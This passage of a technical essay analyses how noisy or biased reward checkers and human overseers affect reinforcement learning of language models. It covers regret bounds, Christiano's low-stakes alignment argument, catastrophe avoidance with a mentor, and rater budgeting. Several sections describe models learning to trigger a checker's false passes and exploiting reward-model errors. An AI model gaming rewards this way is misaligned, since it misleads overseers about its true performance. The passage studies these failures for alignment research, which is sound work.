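Passing bad answers also did more damage than failing good ones at the same J. Rad and colleagues connect this to the final rates of 1/t² and 1/t, but by those rates the checker that never fails a good answer should have done better, and it did worse. The start of training offers a better explanation. When 87% of answers are bad, the checker that passes no bad answers fails nearly every answer, so s is only about 0.19. The checker that never fails a good answer passes 70% of the bad ones, and its s is about 0.44. Dividing J by s gives 1.6 for the first checker and 0.7 for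 the second, so learning starts more than twice as fast with the first. This explanation fits the results only roughly, since the same calculation gives about 1.5 for the checker with J = 0.7, which did better than either.

### Reversing whole questions

A researcher can also reverse the marks for a whole question, so that every wrong answer passes and every right one fails. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of imperfect checkers, including one by Lv and colleagues (2025) that reversed the marks on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.85% when trained on correct marks. It kept about 95% of the gain with a signal factor of only 0.2. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the marks on 30% of the questions, even though the signal factor was higher,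 at 0.4.

These errors only partly meet the theory's conditions. Flips are independent from one question to the next, but all the answers to a question share the same flip. If a question comes up again with the same flip, the new error is not independent of the earlier one.

The Qwen result is also open to doubt. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points out that methods using noisy or random rewards, including that of Lv and colleagues, have not carried over from Qwen models to Llama or OLMo. According to Gupta and Joshi, another group raised the MATH-500 accuracy of the related Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points with purely random rewards, compared with 29.1 points for correct ones. Random rewards have J = 0, so the gain cannot have come from information in the marks. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, that model could fill in the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B,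 so it had probably seen many of the problems before.

This doesn't fully explain Lv and colleagues' result. Their Qwen model learned nothing when they reversed the marks on half of the questions, so the marks must have mattered when they reversed 40%. But the size of the gain may reflect Qwen more than the effect of noise in general. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so this caution applies well beyond one experiment.

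Flipping the marks on individual answers can do more harm than reversing every mark in a question's group of answers. Gupta and Joshi report that Plesner and colleagues reversed up to 15% of groups and stayed within 2 points of the clean result, while flipping 10% of individual marks lowered the result by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The theory allows both kinds of error. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain the difference. If all eight answers in a group are correct, reversing the whole group leaves the marks equal, so nothing changes. But if the checker flips one mark, that answer gets a score of −2.65 and the others get +0.38. At a flip rate of 10%, at least one mark is flipped in 57% of such groups. The false differences average out across groups, but they make each update noisier.

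El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses from independent flips. According to the survey, they trained several models for a fixed number of passes over the data, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The researchers also left out clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change an answer's probability. In a short test, restoring clipping recovered about 6 points.

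The large losses in this study don't contradict the theory, even though the errors meet its conditions. A learner needs more labels when they are noisy, and this study kept the number fixed. The penalty also shifts the end point of training when J falls, so longer training might not have closed the gap.

### Correcting the reward

Cai and colleagues (2025) tested two ways to try to correct the reward using a checker's known error rates. Their backward correction uses both rates, as the corrected loss does, and becomes unstable when J is small. Their forward correction needs only α, the rate at which the checker rejects good answers. To estimate α during training, they had a small language model recheck about 10% of the rejected answers.

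Checkers differ greatly in these rates. On MATH-500, Cai and colleagues found that a rule-based checker failed 10.4% of good answers and passed no bad ones, which gives J = 0.90. A language model used as the checker failed 16.2% of good answers and passed 33.6% of bad ones, so its J was 0.50.

If the flip rates are the same for every question, the theory predicts little benefit from correction, because the better policy still has the higher average mark. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any correction that adds a constant to the marks or multiplies them by a positive constant. Cai and colleagues therefore applied their correction after this step, as did El Mansouri and colleagues.

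Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction helped most when the checker's errors depended on the answer's format, raising the score from 20.4 to 31.2 points. The theory doesn't cover such errors, because a checker that rejects one format treats two equally good answers differently. With real checkers, the gain over a rule-based reward was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics after estimating the error rates on a labelled sample.

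### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about noisy data. They replaced correct answer keys with answers from the model that had been marked wrong. When they checked these answers, 16.4% turned out to be right, because the original key was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent answer. A model trained on data believed to be entirely wrong can therefore still learn correct answers, which makes noise look less harmful than it is.

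Truly wrong keys reduced accuracy. According to Gupta and Joshi, average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. With all keys wrong, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 9.0 points. The forward correction failed even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates. Rechecking the keys was the only remedy that worked.

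Gupta and Joshi reconcile this with the more optimistic studies by distinguishing between kinds of error. With independent flips at p = 0.4, a right answer passes 60% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time on every question, so more attempts at any question favour the right answer. If the answer key is wrong, the right answer never passes and one particular wrong answer always does. On that question J is negative, and further attempts reinforce the wrong answer. A single pair of error rates for the whole dataset can't correct this, because it applies the same correction to questions with right and wrong keys.

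The wrong keys also do more harm because they match mistakes the model often makes. Suppose a key is an arbitrary wrong answer that makes up 1% of the model's attempts. Only about 8% of groups of eight attempts will contain it. In the other groups every answer fails, so the algorithm makes no update and the wrong key does no harm. If the key is instead a mistake that makes up 40% of the attempts, 98% of groups will contain it, so the algorithm will reinforce it almost every time.

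Another experiment in the survey used the model's most common answer to each question as the key. Early in training, only 37% of these keys were right, but 92% of the marks were, because most wrong answers didn't match the wrong keys either and so were correctly marked wrong.

The studies also conflict less than they first appear to. Lv and colleagues' Qwen model lost 3.8 points with 40% of questions reversed, which lies between Zhu and Kang's losses at 10% and 100%. The experiments used different training set-ups, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the distinction between random and model-aligned errors better explains why the correction failed than how large the losses were. Zhu and Kang's errors depend on the question and on the model's habits, so their study shows what can happen when the regret theory's conditions fail, but doesn't test the theory itself.

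### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The most damaging errors depend on a feature of the answer that the model can control. Suppose a checker fails 10% of good answers and passes 1% of bad ones, so J is 0.89. If all the bad answers it passes share some feature, and answers with that feature always pass, then reinforcement learning favours the feature, because good answers without it pass only 90% of the time. As the model uses the feature more often, the share of bad answers that pass rises from 1% towards 100%, and J becomes negative.

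Egashira and colleagues (2026) used arithmetic tasks to compare random errors with false passes that the model could learn to trigger. According to Gupta and Joshi, random errors mostly delayed learning. With the triggerable false passes, the model's true accuracy stopped improving or collapsed, sometimes even though the errors were rare at first. The damage depended on how often the model initially produced the feature that triggered false passes and how much reward it gained by doing so. A feature that worked only half the time did not cause this damage, because honest answers earned more reward.

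The random flips in this study meet the theory's conditions, but the triggered errors do not, because they make β differ between policies, so the shift in observed reward no longer cancels. A policy that always uses the feature would have a perfect observed record while giving only bad answers.

Some systematic errors don't lead to collapse. In one programming study in the survey, incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20, and false passes did not become more common over 800 steps. When another group corrected the false rejections of a rule-based mathematics checker, accuracy rose from 51.82% to 54.46%. A false rejection slows learning by withholding a reward from a good answer, but it doesn't directly reward a bad one.

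The error rates can also change as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker without an answer key that caught 68% of bad answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. With the stronger model, J would be negative if the checker failed more than 17% of good answers. The checker failed 49.0% of good answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest, so J could be negative on hard problems and positive on easy ones. These measurements come from fixed sets of answers, and nobody has yet shown that the same decline happens during reinforcement learning.

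Mixing in marks from a fully reliable checker can limit the damage, but the model may need many of them. Egashira and colleagues found that when they used such a checker at every tenth training step, learning was delayed instead of stalling. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the feature.

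## What the regret bound guarantees about an overseen system

The regret bound suggests that if people keep labelling the answers of an AI system in everyday use, the system should eventually do about as well as an acceptable policy, even if the labels are noisy. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes this argument in *Low stakes alignment* for a system with an accurate training objective, and the results on flipped labels extend it to overseers who err at random.

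### The low-stakes argument

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When new kinds of problems arrive, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining on them corrects this.

Ordinary regret compares policies on the same sequence of problems, whereas a real system's decisions can affect the problems it meets later. Christiano allows for this in the way he prices each decision. Let U[t](y) be the expected total value if the system outputs y in round t and an aligned model, one that acts as its overseers would want, makes every later decision. If y[t] is the system's actual output and y*[t] is the aligned model's, then

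cost of round t = U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t])

The value U[t](y[t]) equals U[t+1](y*[t+1]), because in both cases the system decides through round t and the aligned model decides every later round. When we sum the costs, the second term of each round's cost cancels the first term of the next. The sum is the value of aligned decisions in every round minus the value of the decisions the system actually made.

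Christiano aims to keep total regret over T decisions to order ρk√T, where ρ is the most that one output can change the total value and k is the delay, in rounds, before the system can learn from a decision. Ignoring constants, a delay of 100 rounds gives an average regret of 0.1ρ per decision over a million decisions. With a delay of 1,000 rounds, the average is ρ, so the bound guarantees nothing.

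Delay does less harm when the learner chooses among K fixed policies. The learner can run k copies of exponential weights that take turns, so that each copy's label arrives before it plays again. Each copy plays T/k rounds, and the copies' regret bounds add up to 2√(kT ln K)/(1 − 2p). Quadrupling the delay therefore only doubles the bound.

To reach his goal, Christiano proposes training on a loss that is correct on average. Corrected labels provide such a loss when flips are random. The full argument for noisy raters has five premises:

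1. No single mistake is very costly.
2. Training continues while the system is in use.
3. The learner attains the regret bound.
4. The comparison set contains an acceptable policy.
5. The raters' errors average out.

If all five conditions hold, the system's average loss falls to roughly that of the acceptable policy or below. Noisy raters delay this but don't prevent it. At p = 0.3, for example, the system needs 6.25 times as many labels as it would without noise.

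### How a small average can hide a disaster

Regret is a sum, so it doesn't show whether the harm is spread over many rounds or concentrated in one. For 1,000 policies, a million rounds and p = 0.3, the bound allows about 13,141 extra bad answers, or 1.3 per hundred. A learner with a regret of 3,000 so far could give 10,000 bad answers in a row and still satisfy the bound. Rescaling the losses so that a disaster has a loss of 1 and an ordinary bad answer has a loss of 0.001 doesn't help, because the bound is still about 13,141, which is enough for that many disasters.

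Even if the risk of an irreparable mistake shrinks over time, the system can still be likely to make one eventually. Suppose the chance of such a mistake in round t is 0.01/√t. Over 10,000 rounds, the average risk per round is only 0.02%, but the system has a 14% chance of getting through all of them without an irreparable mistake. Over a million rounds, the average risk is ten times smaller, but the chance of avoiding such a mistake is almost zero.

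Christiano's definition excludes such cases by requiring that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. A regret bound can't establish that this requirement is met, because that depends on the system's abilities and the safeguards around it. He treats preventing catastrophes as a separate problem.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies that problem by replacing the sum of payoffs with a product. Each round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds. The learner never sees the payoffs, but it can ask a mentor to show what she would do with the current input. Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds minus the learner's. The aim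 is for regret to shrink to zero as T grows, while the learner asks for help in a smaller and smaller share of rounds.

Their Theorem 4.1 shows that this is impossible in general. Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, each with its own safe action. The wrong action has a 0.005% risk of catastrophe in the middle of a section and none at the edges. A learner that asks for help 1,000 times in a million rounds can find the safe action in at most 1,000 sections, so it has to guess in the others. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000, while the mentor's is 100%.

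The task becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough for ordinary online learning. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm runs exponential weights on a finite list of policies that approximates this class. It asks for help in randomly chosen rounds, and also whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input on which the mentor took the action the algorithm would take. The exponential weights limit the number of mistakes. The requests triggered by distance limit how bad each mistake can be, under the assumption that an action the mentor chose for one input is almost as good for a similar one.

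This guarantee is much stronger than an ordinary regret bound, but it weakens quickly as inputs become more complex. If n numbers describe each input, the regret over T rounds is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), leaving out logarithms and other factors. With n = 1 and a million rounds, this gives a regret of 0.01 and questions in 10% of rounds. With n = 10, it gives 0.52 and 72%, and describing a language model's input usually takes far more than ten numbers.

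The mentor also has to be more reliable than a rater. Plaut and colleagues assume that she always shows the action her policy prescribes, and they recommend a mentor who is almost always safe. If she sometimes made mistakes, the learner could reuse one wrong demonstration on every similar input, and later labels could not make up for even one catastrophe.

### When training stops

Developers often train a system and then release a fixed version. The regret bound covers the training rounds, but not what the fixed version does on new kinds of problems.

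A weaker guarantee holds if the problems come from the same distribution before and after release. The developer can pick a training round at random and release the learner as it stood in that round. Its expected loss on a new problem exceeds the best policy's by at most the average regret during training. For 1,000 policies, 100,000 rounds and p = 0.3, this bound is about 4.2 extra bad answers per hundred. If the distribution changes, the released version could be wrong on every problem, and no later label would correct it.

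Continued training doesn't require a label for every answer. Suppose the overseer labels a random 1% of ten million answers, and nothing about an answer reveals whether she will label it. By the earlier rule for missing labels, the bound is ten times as large as if she labelled every answer. At p = 0.3, that is again about 4.2 extra bad answers per hundred, because she still gives 100,000 labels. But the guarantee now covers all ten million answers, even if the problems change along the way.

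Adapting to a change can still take a long time. Suppose policy A has made 10,000 fewer mistakes than policy B, and then a new kind of problem arrives on which A is always wrong and B is always right. Exponential weights keeps favouring A for about another 10,000 rounds, until B has caught up. Symmetric label noise doesn't lengthen this delay on average, because it shrinks A's old lead and B's new gains in the same proportion.

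The learner's regret stays low during those 10,000 rounds because A is still the best fixed policy overall. The bound guarantees good behaviour after a change only if the comparison set contains a policy that handles both the old and new problems. Christiano acknowledges that his aligned model changes as the system learns, while standard bounds use a fixed comparison. He expects similar methods to work for a changing comparison, and would also accept a comparison with the most capable aligned model at the end of training.

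### Whether neural networks attain the bound

The explicit bounds in earlier sections are for algorithms such as exponential weights, but developers train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on recent examples. Treating every setting of the parameters as a separate policy is impractical. With a billion parameters of 16 bits each, ln K is about 11 billion, so the bound falls below T only after about 44 billion labels, or 280 billion at p = 0.3. No computer could store a weight for each policy, either.

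Christiano notes that the √T bound for gradient descent requires a convex loss, and that a neural network's loss is not convex. He still expects something similar to hold, and writes that all the experiments he knows of are "broadly consistent with the theoretical picture". He would change his mind if he saw evidence to the contrary.

The objection is that experiments can support this expectation only for the kinds of problems they include, whereas a regret bound covers every possible sequence. For some networks, no learner can have a useful bound of this kind. In *Online Learning of Neural Networks*, Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel (2025) study networks whose units output only a sign, plus or minus. They prove that for some of these networks and some sequences of inputs, every learner makes a number of mistakes that grows exponentially with the input dimension, even with perfect labels.

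Better bounds are possible if no input falls too close to any unit's threshold. If the smallest distance to a threshold, called the margin, is γ and the network has L layers, a specially designed learner makes at most about 1/γ^(4L+2) mistakes, ignoring logarithmic factors. For three layers and a margin of 0.1, the bound is still about 10¹⁴ mistakes.

*Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control* (Chen, Minasyan and colleagues, 2021) shows that gradient descent's average regret can be made as small as desired if the network is wide enough, training lasts long enough, and the loss is convex in the network's output, as the logistic loss is. In such a wide network, the parameters barely move from their random starting values, so the loss is almost convex in the parameters.

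Symmetric label noise should again raise this bound by no more than a factor of 1/(1 − 2p). The bound is proportional to the maximum steepness of the loss. Correcting the logistic loss for the noise multiplies its maximum steepness by (1 − p)/(1 − 2p), which is 1.75 at p = 0.3, and the corrected loss is still convex.

However, the theorem requires networks far wider than practical ones. Halving the average regret requires 64 times the width. The width must also grow as k³⁶, where k is now the number of well-separated inputs on which the network can produce any outputs the developer wants, so doubling k multiplies the required width by about 69 billion. The comparison set contains only networks close to the starting values, so the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training competes with every network of the same size.

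Christiano answers worries about gradient descent by comparing the system with the best model that training can find, rather than the best that exists. This makes the regret bound easier to believe but harder to rely on, because training must now be able to find an acceptable model. If the best model it can find gives bad answers 10% of the time, a system with no regret may do so too. Christiano accepts this requirement, arguing that any satisfactory alignment method already has to explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one.

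### Reward models trained in advance

The regret argument also assumes that the overseer labels the learner's own answers during training. With the two-stage method, developers instead train the system on the scores of a reward model built from labels collected earlier. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) shows that worst-case regret is low if the reward model's expected error on test data is low enough. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which optimising the scores can produce a policy with high regret. Similar problems can persist even if developers penalise the system for moving away from its starting policy.

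One cause is the kind of error described in the previous section, which a model can learn to trigger. Suppose a reward model judges every answer correctly except one type that is fluent but false, which it scores highest. If that type makes up 1% of the data, the reward model is 99% accurate, but a policy that gives only such answers is always wrong. An error rate below 1% would mean the reward model judged at least some of these answers correctly, but if they made up only 0.1% of the data, a reward model with 99.9% accuracy could still misjudge them all.

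A reward model that memorises noisy labels also turns random errors into lasting ones, because it repeats each misjudgment whenever the same type of answer comes up. The system can then learn to exploit these errors. With fresh labels, each such answer would get a new and probably correct judgment. Updating the reward model with labels on the system's latest answers would restore part of this protection.

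### Comparing noise with bias

The remaining premise is that rater errors average out. Earlier sections gave reasons to doubt this for human raters, and a calculation shows how much it matters. Compare an overseer who flips 30% of labels at random with one who is consistent but biased. For the random overseer, Resler and Mansour's bound is

2√(T ln K)/(1 − 0.6) = 5√(T ln K)

For the biased overseer, let b be the most her errors can change the average gap between two policies. The learner's regret on the observed losses is at most 2√(T ln K), and its true regret can exceed this by at most b per round, so the bound on its true regret with this overseer is 2√(T ln K) + bT. The table shows both bounds for 1,000 policies, with b = 0.01.

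| Rounds | Random overseer, p = 0.3 | Biased overseer, b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,314 | 626 |
| 100,000 | 4,156 | 2,662 |
| 620,000 | 10,347 | 10,339 |
| 1,000,000 | 13,141 | 15,257 |
| 10,000,000 | 41,556 | 116,623 |

The bounds are equal when 3√(T ln K) = bT, which gives T = 9 ln K/b², or about 620,000 rounds. Halving the bias quadruples this to about 2.5 million rounds. With b = 0.1, the biased overseer has the worse bound after about 6,200 rounds.

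Mislabelling just 0.5% of items can produce a bias of 0.01, because when two policies give opposite verdicts on an item, a wrong label changes the gap between their losses by 2. Suppose policy A is always right and policy B is wrong on 0.8% of items. If the overseer shares B's mistake on 0.5% of items and is right on the rest, A has an observed loss of 0.5% and B only 0.3%. Given enough rounds, the learner settles on B and gives 0.8 more bad answers per hundred than it would with A, even though the overseer is right 99.5% of the time. With the random overseer, who is right only 70% of the time, the average regret tends to zero.

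The figure of 620,000 rounds comes from comparing upper bounds, not actual regret. A bias that favours the best policy, for example, adds no regret. The bound for random errors is also loose. Using the exact average square of the loss estimates, as in an earlier section, lowers it from 5√(T ln K) to about 3.04√(T ln K), and the bounds then cross at about 75,000 rounds. Whatever the constants, if a bias adds a fixed amount of regret in every round, the total eventually exceeds any multiple of √T.

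This kind of harm can occur even when no single decision matters much. Christiano warns that a low-stakes situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand. If overseers consistently approve of these changes, further training reinforces them.

### What this implies for spending on raters

The same money can be spent on reducing random errors or on buying more labels. Lowering p from 0.3 to 0.2 makes each label worth 2.25 of the old ones, so it is worthwhile if the cost per label rises by less than that factor.

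Rules that make raters more consistent can still make the system worse. Suppose a new set of rules lowers p from 0.3 to 0.1 but introduces a shared bias of 0.01. The bound changes from 5√(T ln K) to 2.5√(T ln K) + 0.01T. For 1,000 policies, the new bound is lower for about the first 430,000 rounds and higher after that. Agreement between raters would rise in either case, so the developer can't use it to judge whether the rules are worth adopting.

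The length of the run also determines which kind of error to reduce first. If an overseer has a flip rate of 0.3 and a bias of 0.01, removing the random errors lowers the bound by about 2,490 over 100,000 rounds, while removing the bias lowers it by 1,000. Over ten million rounds, removing the random errors lowers the bound by about 24,900, and removing the bias lowers it by 100,000.

Finding a bias requires comparing the labels with more reliable judgments, such as those of experts with more time. When there are only two policies to compare, this can take few checks. If the policies disagree on 10% of items, a random sample of 4,000 items contains about 400 disagreements. Checking only those 400 is enough to estimate the true gap between the policies with a standard error of at most about 0.005, which is small enough to reveal many biases that would matter over a long run.
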